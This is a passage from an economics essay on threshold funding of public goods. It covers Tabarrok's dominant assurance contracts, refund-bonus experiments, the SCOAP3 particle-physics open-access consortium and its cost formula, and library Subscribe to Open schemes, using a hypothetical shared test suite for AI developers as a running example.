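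For the developers, let *K* be 5, *S* be $10m and *F* be $1m. A developer that accepts gains $1m if anyone else refuses, and $10m if everyone else accepts. A developer that refuses gets nothing, because the organiser builds the suite only if all five accept. Accepting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. All five accept, and the organiser never pays the $1m. Tabarrok compares this with deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run because depositors know it exists.

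Who gains from the suite depends on the price the organiser sets. A profit-seeking organiser would set it just under $20m and keep almost $50m. Tabarrok expects competition between organisers to push the price down towards $10m, although the developers would then have to agree on an organiser.

Requiring all five acceptances also gives each developer a veto. If the organiser requires only four, at $12.5m each, then exactly four developers accept in every equilibrium where none of them randomises, and the suite gets built. But each acceptor gains $7.5m while the developer that stays out gains $20m, so each would prefer to be the one that stays out. If the organiser can keep non-payers from using the suite, this problem disappears, because accepting is then the best choice whatever the minimum. The contract therefore works better for a club good than for an open one.

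### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

Everyone who accepts Tabarrok's contract pays the same price. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014), contributors choose how much to pledge. If the campaign falls short, they get their money back plus a bonus proportional to their pledge.

Here is the fifth developer's position again, with a $50m target and a 20 percent bonus.

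| Pledged by the other four in total | Fifth pledges $10m, refund only | Fifth pledges $10m, refund and bonus | Fifth pledges nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | +$2m | $0 |
| $30m | $0 | +$2m | $0 |
| $40m | +$10m | +$10m | $0 |
| $50m | +$10m | +$10m | +$20m |

Pledging to a hopeless campaign now earns $2m. Free riding still pays if the others cover the whole cost.

In theory, the fund should never have to pay the bonus. Suppose pledges stop at $40m. Any developer could pledge another $1m and collect an extra $200,000 when the campaign fails, so $40m can't be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies at $45m and $49m, so pledges rise to just below the target. At that point, the five developers would together receive almost $10m in bonuses if the campaign failed, but would gain $50m, the suite's value minus its cost, if it succeeded. Since they gain more from success as a group, at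 least one of them must also gain more individually, and that developer would pledge the remainder.

The argument holds only if the bonus pool is smaller than the good's net value. With a 120 percent bonus, five developers that had each pledged just under $10m would each gain nearly $12m if the fundraiser failed and $10m if it succeeded, so none would want to pledge the remainder.

The bonus also limits how unequal the shares can be. A developer pledging *g* million dollars prefers success to the bonus only if 20 − *g* is more than 0.2 × *g*, which means a pledge below about $16.7m. As the bonus rate approaches 100 percent, that limit falls towards $10m, and an equal split becomes the only stable one. If the developers valued the suite differently, the limits would push them towards paying in proportion to those values. A large enough bonus could partly replace an agreed formula for dividing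 the cost, but its sponsor would need close to $50m in reserve.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment, in which players made a single decision without seeing one another's pledges. The experiment varied the bonus size, the group size and what players knew. Players mostly responded to the bonus as the theory predicts. As in other games, they chose better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. In 2019, Cason and Zubrickas let players watch pledges arrive, offered a bonus on any pledge and varied the number of projects open at once.

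Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, reused some of those groups and added many more. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, an amount between 20 and 100. These values added up to 600 on average, which gives a step return of 2, the same as for the developers' suite. Students could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw, and two projects always competed for their money. Failed campaigns returned all pledges, and some also paid a 20 percent bonus, either on every pledge or only on pledges from the first minute.

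| | No bonus | 20% bonus on all pledges | 20% bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns reaching the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus cost per campaign | – | 21 | 13 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Fundraiser's average return if the project costs 250 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

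Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost much less. When students could earn the bonus at any time, they tended to hold back until the end. Among campaigns that got close enough for one student to profit by completing them, the median reached that point after 110 of the 120 seconds, which left little time to settle who would pay the rest. With the early bonus, the median was 58 seconds. Under every rule, success became rarer in later rounds as students learned to wait.

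Smaller bonuses raised the success rate less. Only 49 percent of campaigns succeeded with a 10 percent bonus on early pledges, not much better than with no bonus.

Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) presents a newer experiment by the same three economists on a related problem. A land developer needs several owners to sell, and each owner hopes to hold out for more. Promising a bonus to owners who agreed to sell, to be paid if the deal collapsed, made successful deals nearly twice as common by the second half of the sessions.

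These effects are sizeable, but nearly all the evidence comes from students in laboratories, and Tabarrok or Zubrickas helped run each of these experiments. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) reports a pilot field experiment on assurance contracts. No one has yet tested refund bonuses on the scale of the Florida and Australian mailings.

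### Who puts up the bonus money

A fundraiser could finance bonuses by asking for more than the project costs. The last two rows of the Purdue table are based on assumed targets roughly 10 and 20 percent above cost. The early bonus then left the fundraiser slightly better off than no bonus, because more campaigns succeeded. Cason and colleagues conclude that bonuses can pay for themselves. But at the lower margin, the gain from the early bonus is one experimental dollar per campaign, well within the statistical uncertainty, and the bonus on all pledges eliminated most of the fundraiser's return.

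Financing bonuses this way also depends on running many campaigns, so that surpluses from the successful ones cover the bonuses owed on the failed ones. A fund for one $50m test suite runs only one campaign. If that campaign narrowly misses its target, the fund owes up to $10m in bonuses and has no surplus to pay them from.

The developers could contribute to a bonus pool themselves, but someone would have to persuade them to do so, so an outside sponsor seems more realistic. A sponsor spends $10m of seed money if the campaign succeeds, but spends $10m set aside for bonuses only if the campaign fails. In the Purdue experiment, the early bonus cost about 4 percent of the target per campaign, which would be roughly $2m on a $50m fund. The sponsor would still need the full $10m on hand and would have to accept that its money might go to AI companies without producing a test suite.

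### Pledging in the hope of failure

Some contributors may want only the bonus. A company with no use for the suite that pledges $5m gains $1m if the campaign fails and loses $5m if it succeeds. The pledge is worth making if the company puts the chance of success below one in six. Enough such pledges could push a poor project past its funding target and leave these contributors paying for it. In a talk recorded in Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok took a question about projects that should not be funded. The Purdue experiment doesn't show how bonuses affect such projects, because every project in it was worth more than it cost.

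The risk of paying out may discourage fundraisers from offering bonuses on weak projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested this with investments whose returns went only to those who invested. Entrepreneurs knew whether their project was good, while investors had only unreliable hints about its quality. Entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without.

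Because there are only five developers and they can talk to each other, they could also pledge just under $50m, collect almost $10m in bonuses, and then build the suite under a private agreement. The theory assumes the project ends if the fundraising fails, but companies in regular contact could continue it. The sponsor could require them to repay the bonuses if they funded similar work soon afterwards. The sponsor would also need binding pledges, since a developer that could withdraw at the last minute could make the fundraising fail and leave the others to collect bonuses.

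### When nobody knows what the good is worth to others

The case for never paying a bonus is cleanest when the organiser knows how much each contributor values the good. Tabarrok also analysed what happens when those values are private and the organiser, who knows only how they are distributed, offers everyone the same terms. People accept if their own value is above some cut-off, *V\**. The organiser's expected income, after paying any bonuses, is then

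*V\** × *K* × the probability that exactly *K* people accept

Income depends on exactly *K* people accepting because each acceptor knows that they would lose the good by refusing only in that case. If people's values for the good are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the contract that earns the organiser the most money succeeds only about half the time, even for a good that costs nothing to produce. In another example, with 100 people whose values are clustered closely around the average, the contract succeeds more than 99 percent of the time.

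Under the formula, expected profit shrinks relative to the good's total value as the crowd grows. Tabarrok wrote that when people's values are evenly spread, expected profit grows in proportion to the number of people. A forum post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that it grows only with the square root of that number. The formula supports the post, because the chance of getting exactly *K* acceptances falls as the crowd grows. If values lie between $0 and $1, the organiser can expect a profit of about $2 with 100 people, for whom the good is worth $50 in total, and about $20 with 10,000 people, for whom it is worth $5,000.

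Uncertainty about how much each developer values the suite is a problem even with only five developers. If each one's value could be anything from zero to $40m, with every amount equally likely, the suite would be worth more than its $50m cost about 97 percent of the time. But under Tabarrok's formula, an organiser that had to cover its costs on average could get it built at most about a third of the time. Outside money for the bonuses would improve those odds. Letting developers choose their own pledges would too, if they behaved like the Purdue students, who also kept their values private.

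Another forum post, *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, attributes the rarity of these contracts to a lack of awareness among producers of public goods. Uncertainty about how much contributors value the good seems at least as likely a reason. An organiser with only five possible contributors can ask each of them what the suite is worth before setting the terms, but a developer that expects its answer to affect the price has good reason to understate that value.

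## SCOAP3: a physics consortium that divides costs by share of publications

SCOAP3, the Sponsoring Consortium for Open Access Publishing in Particle Physics, has pooled money from libraries, research funders and laboratories since 2014 to pay publishers, who make particle-physics articles free to read and charge authors nothing. It charges each country according to how much that country's researchers publish. Anyone can count publications, so SCOAP3 doesn't need to ask contributors what open access is worth to them. Countries that pay nothing get the same articles, so free riding is easy.

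### Paying for articles that were already free

Particle physicists have posted drafts of their articles on arXiv, a free online archive, since 1991. *SCOAP3* (2015), a presentation by CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that runs the consortium, reports that arXiv held 97 percent of the field's journal content. Nine in ten particle physicists used arXiv even when a journal version existed. Libraries still subscribed to the journals because they organised peer review and physicists' careers depended on publishing in them. *A road long travelled* (Schimmer, 2013) reports that one leading journal could cost an institute up to €10,000 a year, or €5m across the 500 or so institutes active in the field.

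SCOAP3's founders believed that libraries already spent enough on these subscriptions to pay for open publication, if they could redirect the money. Publishers would cut their subscription prices, libraries would put the savings into a common fund, and CERN would pay the publishers from it.

CERN's *Annex 5 to the Memorandum of Understanding* (2013), which contains the terms for publishers, gives the example of a library that pays $1,000 for a journal that SCOAP3 covers completely and $5,000 for one that it half covers. The library's bill must fall by at least $3,500, which the library can pay into the fund without spending more than before. But publishers had to offer the same cut to every subscriber, including libraries that did not join SCOAP3 and kept the savings.

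### Assembling the coalition

CERN began consulting the field in 2005, and a task force set up by its director-general, Robert Aymar, produced a plan in 2007. Naim's *SCOAP3 and the quest for open access* describes the many years CERN staff then spent persuading institutions to join. Jisc, which negotiates with publishers for British universities, joined in 2008, six years before SCOAP3 launched.

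Most of the field's articles appeared in just six journals from four publishers, which helped. In 2012 CERN asked publishers to bid a price per article, ranked the journals by quality and price, and worked down the list within a budget of €10m a year. It selected twelve journals from seven publishers, at prices from €500 to £1,400 per article. CERN would award the final contracts only if funders signed long-term commitments, so the funders' earlier pledges worked somewhat like an assurance contract.

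SCOAP3 then lost almost half the literature it had planned to cover. *Physical Review D*, published by the American Physical Society, had carried 2,989 of the roughly 6,600 eligible articles in the selected journals in 2011, but the society's journals were missing when SCOAP3 started in January 2014 and joined only in 2018. The consortium went ahead with ten journals, institutions from 22 countries and about €5m a year. A threshold fund that required the full original plan would have failed at that point. SCOAP3 could start smaller because making one journal open access is useful even if another stays paywalled.

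### The cost formula

SCOAP3's *Quantitative Analysis of the Geographical Distribution of High-Energy Physics Publications in 2022-2023* (2025) sets out how the consortium divides its costs for 2025 to 2027. Credit for each article is split equally among its authors. An article with two authors in China, one in Germany and one in the United States counts as half an article for China and a quarter each for the other two countries. SCOAP3 adds up each country's fractions over the 14,997 articles its journals published in 2022 and 2023, then divides the total by the number of articles.

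About 10 percent of authors work in more than one country. SCOAP3 assigns them to CERN if they have a post there, then to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Russia, then to the country of any other major particle-physics laboratory that employs them. It assigns the rest to whichever of their countries has the highest income per person, which increases that country's share of the costs.

A country's yearly payment is then

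share of authorship × (three-year budget ÷ 3) × 1.1

The final factor is a 10 percent surcharge to help cover countries that do not pay. The budget for the three years is €31,666,500, and the United States has 16.3 percent of authorship, so it owes

0.163 × (€31,666,500 ÷ 3) × 1.1 ≈ €1.893m a year

The formula gives about €69,700 for the Czech Republic, whose share is 0.6 percent. CERN's *Addendum to the Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which the Czech national technical library signed, sets the payment at €70,000.

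SCOAP3 recalculates the shares for each contract period, which has moved a lot of the cost from the United States to China. In the first period, the American share was 24.3 percent and the Chinese share 5.6 percent. China's share is now 16 percent, almost equal to that of the United States. Without a formula, the partners would have had to renegotiate who pays as Chinese physics grew. However, because the formula is based on publishing, a country whose researchers read the journals but don't publish in them owes nothing.

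Each country decides how to raise its own share. In Britain, about 50 universities contribute each year, and a public research funder pays part of the bill.

### Present size and control of the money

By October 2025, SCOAP3 had more than 3,000 member institutions in 47 countries, regions and territories, and had paid for over 79,000 articles (SCOAP3, 2025). It covers 11 journals, which together publish over 90 percent of the field's articles (Gentil-Beccot, *SCOAP3*, 2026). Its current budget averages about €10.6m a year.

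CERN holds the fund and signs the contracts with publishers, but a governing council of national representatives makes the main decisions. According to SCOAP3's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an executive committee supervises CERN's work and an independent auditor checks it every year. The publishers, who receive the money, have no seats on the council and so do not decide how much to spend.

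### Countries that publish without paying

Physicists can publish in these journals without charge even if their country contributes nothing. Countries missing from SCOAP3's current list of partners account for about 16 percent of authorship. India has the largest share of these, at 6.1 percent, and would owe €708,000 a year. Russia, Brazil and Iran come next. Some wealthy countries are also missing, but they publish little in the field. Singapore would owe €12,000 a year and New Zealand €2,000.

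SCOAP3 introduced the surcharge to make up for countries that "cannot be reasonably expected to contribute". It covers the whole gap only while non-payers hold less than about 9 percent of authorship. If their share is 16 percent, the partners would raise about 92 percent of the budget even if they all paid in full, leaving a shortfall of around €0.8m a year. CERN guarantees the publishers' contracts and absorbs such shortfalls, so the publishers get paid despite the free riding. CERN also provides the staff and systems that run the consortium.

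Libraries that joined SCOAP3 could check how the reductions in their subscription bills were calculated and enforce them. In 2013 NII, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, warned libraries that non-members would be unable to tell whether publishers had really cut their bills, a serious concern for those that bought journals in large packages at a single price. Members' advantage has probably faded, since few libraries still have a subscription bill from before 2014 to compare with. The remaining benefits of membership are mostly a vote in the consortium and some protection if it closes.

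SCOAP3 has kept its national partners, although a commenter on a 2012 blog post called the scheme "inherently unstable" because, once the articles were open, members could cancel whenever their budgets were tight. All 32 partners that CERN listed in April 2015, including three international organisations, are still listed. Australian universities join individually, and the seven named in SCOAP3's *Annex 1 to the Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) are still listed too, along with an eighth. The lists do not show whether every partner paid in full, or whether some libraries stopped contributing while their country stayed in.

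Jisc reports in *SCOAP3 Forum* (Lopez, Gentil-Beccot and colleagues, 2025) that 73 percent of British university libraries were cutting their budgets that year, by 8.2 percent on average, and warns that support for open publishing agreements may fall. Jisc planned to let universities contribute what they could afford. If they contribute less in total, the research funder, CERN or the other partners will have to pay more.

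### If SCOAP3 closes

If SCOAP3 closed, publishers could start charging for subscriptions again. They would have to let the consortium's partners resubscribe at their old prices, subject to "reasonable adjustments", but non-members have no such right under the terms. Articles SCOAP3 has already paid for would stay open permanently. Readers of new articles would lose out, though many could still find a version on arXiv.

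The current contracts run to the end of 2027. SCOAP3's *Question and Answer Session* (2025) called the future after that "uncertain". The governing council has since approved two working groups, starting in January 2026, to plan for the next period.

### Changing what publishers earn

SCOAP3's contracts set a price per article and a maximum payment per year. In 2014 the maximum was based on the number of articles each journal had published in 2011, and publishers had to make any additional articles open access at no charge. The *Journal of High Energy Physics* published 2,009 articles in 2014, but CERN paid for only 1,652. Across all ten journals, it paid for 3,396 out of 4,280. The cap kept costs predictable and removed the temptation to publish weak articles for the fee, but it also meant that journals earned nothing from growing. From 2020, SCOAP3 set aside €2.5m to divide among publishers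 according to how much their journals had grown relative to the field.

Since 2025, payments have also depended on how well publishers support open science. They earn points for things like identifying authors and institutions with standard codes, linking articles to data and software, and making their websites accessible to people with disabilities. SCOAP3 compares each publisher's score with an average weighted by number of articles, then raises or lowers the publisher's price and payment cap by up to 10 percent. A publisher with at least 16 points gets a further 5 percent.

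Under this design, a low-scoring publisher can improve substantially without being paid more, as the 2025 scores show. The average score was 15.41. The American Physical Society scored 20.18, enough for the maximum increase of 15 percent. Springer Nature came next with 13.33, more than 10 percent below the average, so under the formula it and all five lower-scoring publishers would take the maximum cut. Jagiellonian University, which scored 3, could have tripled its score without changing its payment.

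Publishers have still improved. CERN's *SCOAP3 successfully concludes second evaluation period of Open Science Elements* (2026) reports a new average score of 18.68. The maximum score also rose, from 25 to 31, to include new points for links to data and software. But in preliminary results, Gentil-Beccot found that no publisher had made enough progress on those links to earn the new points, so most of the increase in the average probably reflects real improvement on other criteria. Public peer review and accessibility did not improve.

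### Does the scheme lock in publishers' prices?

The cosmologist Peter Coles attacked the scheme in *Particle physics volunteers to be fleeced* (Coles, 2012), soon after CERN announced the selected journals. He argued that subscription prices were already far above the cost of distributing research, and that SCOAP3 would preserve them by paying the same money as publication fees. Physicists who objected could put their papers only on arXiv, but the publishers would still get paid. He saw no reason to spend $1,900 on an article that readers could already get free.

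The consortium replies that its prices have hardly risen. Lopez and colleagues report that partners' payments rose by 7 percent between 2013 and 2024, while general prices in Europe and the United States rose by about 29 to 34 percent. They expect the total increase in payments to reach 16 percent by 2027. These figures cover only partners' payments. The consortium's total costs have risen faster, partly because more journals joined. Spending per article, calculated from totals SCOAP3 publishes, is a better test of whether prices have risen.

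| Contract period | Total spending | Articles | Spending per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | €13.8m | 13,427 | €1,028 |
| 2017–2019 | €22.1m | 18,466 | €1,197 |
| 2020–2022 | €28.0m | 22,098 | €1,267 |
| 2023–2024 | €19.2m | 16,222 | €1,184 |

The cost per article was 15 percent higher in 2023–2024 than in the first period, an increase well below inflation. Some of the increase probably comes from the American Physical Society's journals, which had bid above the average price in 2012. Czech payments are another way to check how costs changed, because the country's share was 0.6 percent in both of the last two calculations. Its yearly bill rose 9 percent, from €64,000 under the previous agreement (CERN 2020) to €70,000 now.

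This addresses the fear of runaway prices better than it addresses Coles's complaint that the starting price was too high. In 2014 SCOAP3 paid an average of €1,042 per article, near the bottom of the €1,000 to €2,000 that Schimmer says most publishers charged for open publication. But Coles thought the whole market was overpriced, so a price that was low by market standards would not have satisfied him.

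The scheme may do more to entrench the journals themselves. Gentil-Beccot, in *10 years of SCOAP3*, acknowledges that free publication in established journals may keep authors from trying new ones. SCOAP3 also decided not to consider new journals for the 2025–2027 contracts, so its current publishers faced less competition than they had in 2012. Rewarding them for open science could also raise costs. *Des incitations financières pour encourager les éditeurs*, a French summary of a January 2025 *Nature* report, includes a warning that publishers may raise their own prices if SCOAP3 pays more for such services.

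### Why it worked in particle physics

SCOAP3 was easier to fund than a new project because libraries were already spending the money on journal subscriptions, and contracts required publishers to reduce those fees. AI developers also spend money testing their own models, but paying into a shared test suite would free up that money only if they stopped doing some of the same work themselves.

The field also had a record of use that was hard to hide or dispute, because articles list their authors and where they work, and the partners agreed to treat publishing as a fair measure of benefit. AI developers could divide costs by revenue or computing power, but those figures come from the companies themselves, which may want to keep them private.

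Particle physics is a small field with few journals. CERN could negotiate with seven publishers and deal with thousands of libraries mainly through national bodies, which broadly fits Olson's small-group route. Physicists were also used to sharing drafts and to dividing the costs of large experiments between countries.

No other field has copied the model in full, although Naim credits it with inspiring other models, including one that makes individual journals open access when enough libraries keep paying. He thinks no field has fully copied it probably because no other institution has been willing to pay the organising costs, as CERN did. CERN accounts for only 1.2 percent of the field's authorship, so its own publishing needs can hardly explain why it paid for staff and covered shortfalls. But its founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, and the countries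 involved already trusted it to manage shared money for physics experiments.

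## Library funding of open journals and books, with and without a threshold

SCOAP3 relied on CERN to collect the money and cover shortfalls. Few fields have an institution willing to do that, so publishers and librarians have tried schemes that need less organising. Under one of them, Subscribe to Open, libraries renew their journal subscriptions as usual, and if enough of them do, the publisher makes that year's articles permanently free for everyone to read. If too few renew, only subscribers can read them. By 2024 more than 180 journals had opened this way, according to Digital Scholarship's *What Have We Learned from Subscribe to Open?*. Other schemes, such as the Open Library of Humanities, have no threshold and publish everything openly while asking libraries to contribute.

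### The terms of the offer

Raym Crow, a consultant, designed Subscribe to Open for the publisher Annual Reviews. The Subscribe to Open Community's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out the original terms. A library takes part by paying its usual invoice, minus a discount. Every current subscriber must take part, or the publisher may keep the year's articles closed. Libraries that paid can read the articles either way, while a library that refused would have to buy a subscription to read closed articles. The payment therefore isn't a donation, which matters to libraries whose purchasing rules forbid them to pay for free resources.

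This is a threshold fund, but contributors lose very little if it misses the threshold. If the journal stays closed, a library that paid still gets the same access it bought the year before. Failure shuts out only the libraries that didn't pay, whereas in the laboratory games it left everyone without the good.

Suppose a library wants a journal that costs $1,000 a year, with a 5 percent discount for taking part. If the publisher really does insist on every subscriber, a library that refuses ends up paying $1,000 for something it could have had for $950, whatever the other libraries do. Taking part is always cheaper, much as accepting is always better in Tabarrok's contract. But suppose there is a probability *p* that the journal will open without this library. Refusing then costs nothing if the journal opens and $1,000 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is

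(1 − *p*) × $1,000

which is less than $950 as soon as *p* is above 5 percent. The calculation leaves out any extras for subscribers and any trouble in resubscribing later.

Requiring every subscriber to renew before a journal opens is risky for the publisher. The American Society for Cell Biology tried this in 2021 with its journal *Molecular Biology of the Cell*. Leader (2021) reports that some subscribers had not renewed by the deadline, so the journal stayed closed and the society ended the experiment. A few libraries had renewed at full price, turning down the offer's 5 percent discount. Publishers usually allow for some normal turnover among subscribers, but that allowance gives each library a chance of reading the journal without paying.

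Annual Reviews kept its threshold private because, it told The Scholarly Kitchen (2019), a blog about academic publishing, libraries might delay or free ride if they expected others to reach a public target. *What is Subscribe to Open (S2O)?*, from the French publisher EDP Sciences, explains that libraries cannot cancel once the publisher has announced whether a journal will open. Multi-year contracts also limit free riding by removing the yearly chance to drop out. The Dutch consortium SURF (2025) signed one with Annual Reviews for 2026 to 2028.

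Many publishers also reserve some access for subscribers. Britain's Royal Society (2026) gives them 20 more years of archives, and EMS Press, owned by the European Mathematical Society, lets them read more than 700 articles before formal publication.

A company that already rented a test suite to five developers could offer to open it on similar terms. Requiring every customer to take part would be less risky with five customers than with a journal's hundreds of subscribers. But if one refused, the suite would stay closed to small companies and outside researchers who had no say in the decision.

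### Which journals opened

Most of the large programmes succeeded in 2026. De Gruyter Brill (2026) opened all 124 of its participating journals, the sixth year running that its whole programme opened. BioOne, which distributes journals for scientific societies and museums, opened 71 in a pilot (Research Information, *BioOne reaches sustainability threshold for 2026 Subscribe to Open pilot*). EMS Press opened 22, Liverpool University Press announced 13 (*An OA modern languages article for every day of the year*, 2026), and the Royal Society opened eight. The American Society for Microbiology opened six for a second year (Research Information, *ASM secures open access for six journals through S2O success*). The Biochemical Society's programme, which covered five titles, succeeded in 2025 (*Celebrating our first year of Subscribe to Open*, 2025).

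It is hard to tell from such announcements how many libraries renewed, because publishers set their own targets and often keep them private. A target based on past subscriptions may also be too low to cover costs. The Royal Society (2025) expected "further financial pain" from the switch, because it would lose the fees authors paid to make individual articles open.

EDP Sciences publishes more detail than most publishers, at least for six mathematics journals it runs with SMAI, a French mathematical society. The percentages below come from *EDP Sciences-SMAI Subscribe to Open program 2023 Transparency Report* (Ruimy, Henri and Véber, 2023) and compare the number of online subscriptions with the number in 2020. They include new subscribers, so they can exceed 100. The last column draws on EDP Sciences' *Open Access Status Update for Mathematics Journals in 2026* (2026) and its updates from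 June and July.

| Journal | Subscriptions, end of 2022 | Subscriptions, February 2023 | When EDP confirmed opening for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Modelling of Natural Phenomena* | 132% | 150% | May |
| *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* | 121% | 128% | May |
| *RAIRO – Operations Research* | 107% | 111% | June |
| *RAIRO – Theoretical Informatics and Applications* | 104% | 106% | June |
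| *ESAIM: Mathematical Modelling and Numerical Analysis* | 99% | 100% | July, after extra support |
| *ESAIM: Control, Optimisation and Calculus of Variations* | 99% | 99% | July, after extra support |

All six journals have opened every year since 2021, but opening them has become harder. EDP Sciences' *Road to Open* (2025) describes a much more difficult campaign that year, in which the last journal in the table opened only because SMAI and the mathematics institute of CNRS, the French national research agency, provided money. In May 2026 EDP warned that four of the six might have to close. EDP Sciences (2026) reported in July that two of the four had reached their targets by June and that additional support from CNRS had opened the other two. The journals that had gained the most subscribers by 2023 reached their targets first, perhaps because they could lose more subscribers before falling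 short.

The six journals ran a deficit even in years when they reached their threshold. In 2023, subscriptions covered 51 percent of their costs and all sources of income together covered 72 percent, according to EDP Sciences' *Open Access and Transparency* (2024). In 2025, all income covered 76 percent. The deficit existed before the journals became open access, so free riding can't explain all of it.

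EDP's journal *Radioprotection* failed to open in 2023, its first year in the programme. It opened in 2024 after the French radiation-protection society contributed money and subscribers renewed their support, according to EDP Sciences' *Here's to the Risk Takers* (2024). *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, a much larger EDP journal, has opened every year since 2022, but EDP Sciences' *Astronomy & Astrophysics to remain Open Access in 2026* (2026) reports that it passed its threshold "only by a limited margin" and that subscriptions have been falling since the switch to open access.

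### Anderson's argument

Rick Anderson, the university librarian at Brigham Young University, thinks such declines are inevitable. In August 2025 he published an article in The Scholarly Kitchen titled *Subscribe-to-Open Is Doomed*.

He starts from the purpose of a library's budget. His own library spends about $12m a year on journals, databases, books and other material. The money belongs to the university, which allocates it so that students and researchers can read what they otherwise couldn't. Publishers depend on this money, but supporting them is a side effect.

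Once a journal is free to read, a library no longer has to pay to give its readers access. The library may still want to pay, but the university has more needs than money, and some of them will seem more urgent. Anderson asks whether a university should help five sociology journals become open or give scholarships to five students who are the first in their families to attend. Universities will choose open publishing in some of these cases, but each time they choose something else, money leaves the system that pays for journals.

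This can happen even when librarians are unselfish and still believe in open access, if somebody who controls the budget notices that the library is paying for something free. Anderson therefore advises librarians to ask their universities before joining, since a university that finds out later may stop trusting them with the money.

He allows that extras for subscribers could keep them paying, but the extras would have to be very valuable. In the $1,000 example, a library that was nearly certain the journal would open without its payment would need extras worth almost $950.

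### The replies

Several commenters on the article thought Anderson had underestimated these extras, especially archives. He replied that a journal that sells access to its archive is still charging for access, and that the archive will probably lose value over time.

Others said that libraries don't reconsider every subscription each year. One commenter with 25 years in science publishing had rarely seen librarians cancel a subscription to a free journal and then restore it when the journal went back behind a paywall. A library director had received no answer to a memo telling her university how much she spent on open access. She had worked under four provosts (chief academic officers) in three years, and doubted that any would soon have time to examine such spending. Anderson answered that past habits are a poor guide, because libraries formed them when they had to pay to read.

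The most direct reply was that a journal will go back behind a paywall if too many libraries leave. But Anderson called the risk to any single library "functionally nonexistent". A library that leaves can read the journal free if enough others pay, and otherwise it can resubscribe, having saved money in the meantime.

That assumes the library still has the money. Commenters pointed out that it might have spent the savings on something else, or the university might have taken them back. The journal would then, in effect, have to sell a new subscription to a library with no spare budget. Anderson agreed, but saw this as another reason for publishers to avoid the model. A library might keep paying if it foresaw the problem, but otherwise the journal would lose it permanently.

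The threat to close must also be believable. David Crotty, another commenter, had seen publishers announce that their income was too low and then open their journals anyway. Neither he nor a commenter who defended the model could name a journal that had opened and later closed. Rauchdobler and colleagues had warned that thresholds a fund adopts by choice have this weakness.

### What the renewals show

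By their third year of open access, most of EDP's mathematics journals had more subscribers than in 2020. They would have lost subscribers as soon as they opened if all libraries had immediately followed Anderson's reasoning. Libraries evidently kept paying for free journals for several years, which supports the commenters who stressed habit and trust.

Anderson's argument is about the longer run, though, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 look more like what he expects. But the timing doesn't show that openness caused the trouble, because many libraries were cutting their budgets in those years. At *Astronomy & Astrophysics*, submissions also rose 40 percent after competing journals began charging authors, costs rose with them, and EDP raised the 2025 subscription price by more than usual. A better test would compare cancellations of open and closed journals from the same publisher at similar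 prices. De Gruyter Brill's six successful years also count against the idea that the model must fail quickly.

The figures give little support to the idea that fear of losing access keeps libraries paying. When EDP announced in February 2022 that *ESAIM: Control, Optimisation and Calculus of Variations* would stay open, its online subscriptions were at 90 percent of the 2020 level, below the 95 percent that Ruimy and colleagues highlight. Late payments raised them to 99 percent by December. In 2025 and 2026, outside money kept the journal open. A library that had followed this history could reasonably put its chance of free access well above the 5 percent in the example.

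EMS Press offers a more direct comparison because it set two targets for the same journals and subscribers in 2026. That year's articles would be open access only if libraries met the first target. Missing the second would only delay improvements, such as more accessible formats for readers with disabilities. Simonite (2026) reports in *EMS Press announces third year of full open access* that libraries met the first target but not the second. They may have paid to avoid losing access, or they may have been willing to pay only their usual bill.

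Some libraries may also cancel by mistake. One commenter on Anderson's article described a librarian who put a collection on her cancellation list because her reports showed no use. The journals had become open access, so her readers no longer had to log in and the reports no longer counted them.

### The Open Library of Humanities

Journals that charge neither readers nor authors cannot threaten to close, and three librarians think this gives libraries too little incentive to support them, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The Open Library of Humanities is a test of that concern. It publishes humanities journals on a shared platform, asks libraries for yearly contributions, and gives those that contribute a say in how it is run.

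Eve (2014), in *All That Glisters*, set out the plan while he was one of its directors. Publishing 250 articles a year would cost about $190,000, with $100,000 for production, $60,000 for staff and $30,000 for overheads. He aimed for 160 libraries to contribute an average of $1,156 each, with larger libraries paying more. The average library would pay $4.62 per article, compared with about $25 and $15.50 per article for subscriptions to two established literary journals.

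The price was low, but a library could read the same articles without paying. Suppose every library valued each of the 250 articles at $15.50, or $3,875 in total. Each dollar a library contributed would fund one part in 190,000 of the year's output, returning about two cents in value to that library and more than $3 to all 160 together. The five developers' per-capita return was much higher, at 40 cents. A library acting only in its own interest would not contribute, and it would lose very little by leaving.

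The archive arXiv, which physicists also use, raised money in a similar way. In 2013 it asked about 126 institutions for a total of $300,000 a year. Each was asked to pledge support for five years and pay $1,500 to $3,000 a year, depending on how much it used arXiv. Fundraising focused on the 200 heaviest institutional users, which accounted for about 75 percent of the downloads arXiv could trace to an institution. This made fundraising easier, but seats on the governing board went mostly to institutions that were already prestigious. Cornell University and the Simons Foundation, a charity, also gave money.

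### Why libraries pay when they don't have to

Eve later said that such schemes had survived free riding because libraries don't always behave as economic models assume, most library staff want open access, and the schemes spread costs so widely that they are often cheaper than the alternatives.

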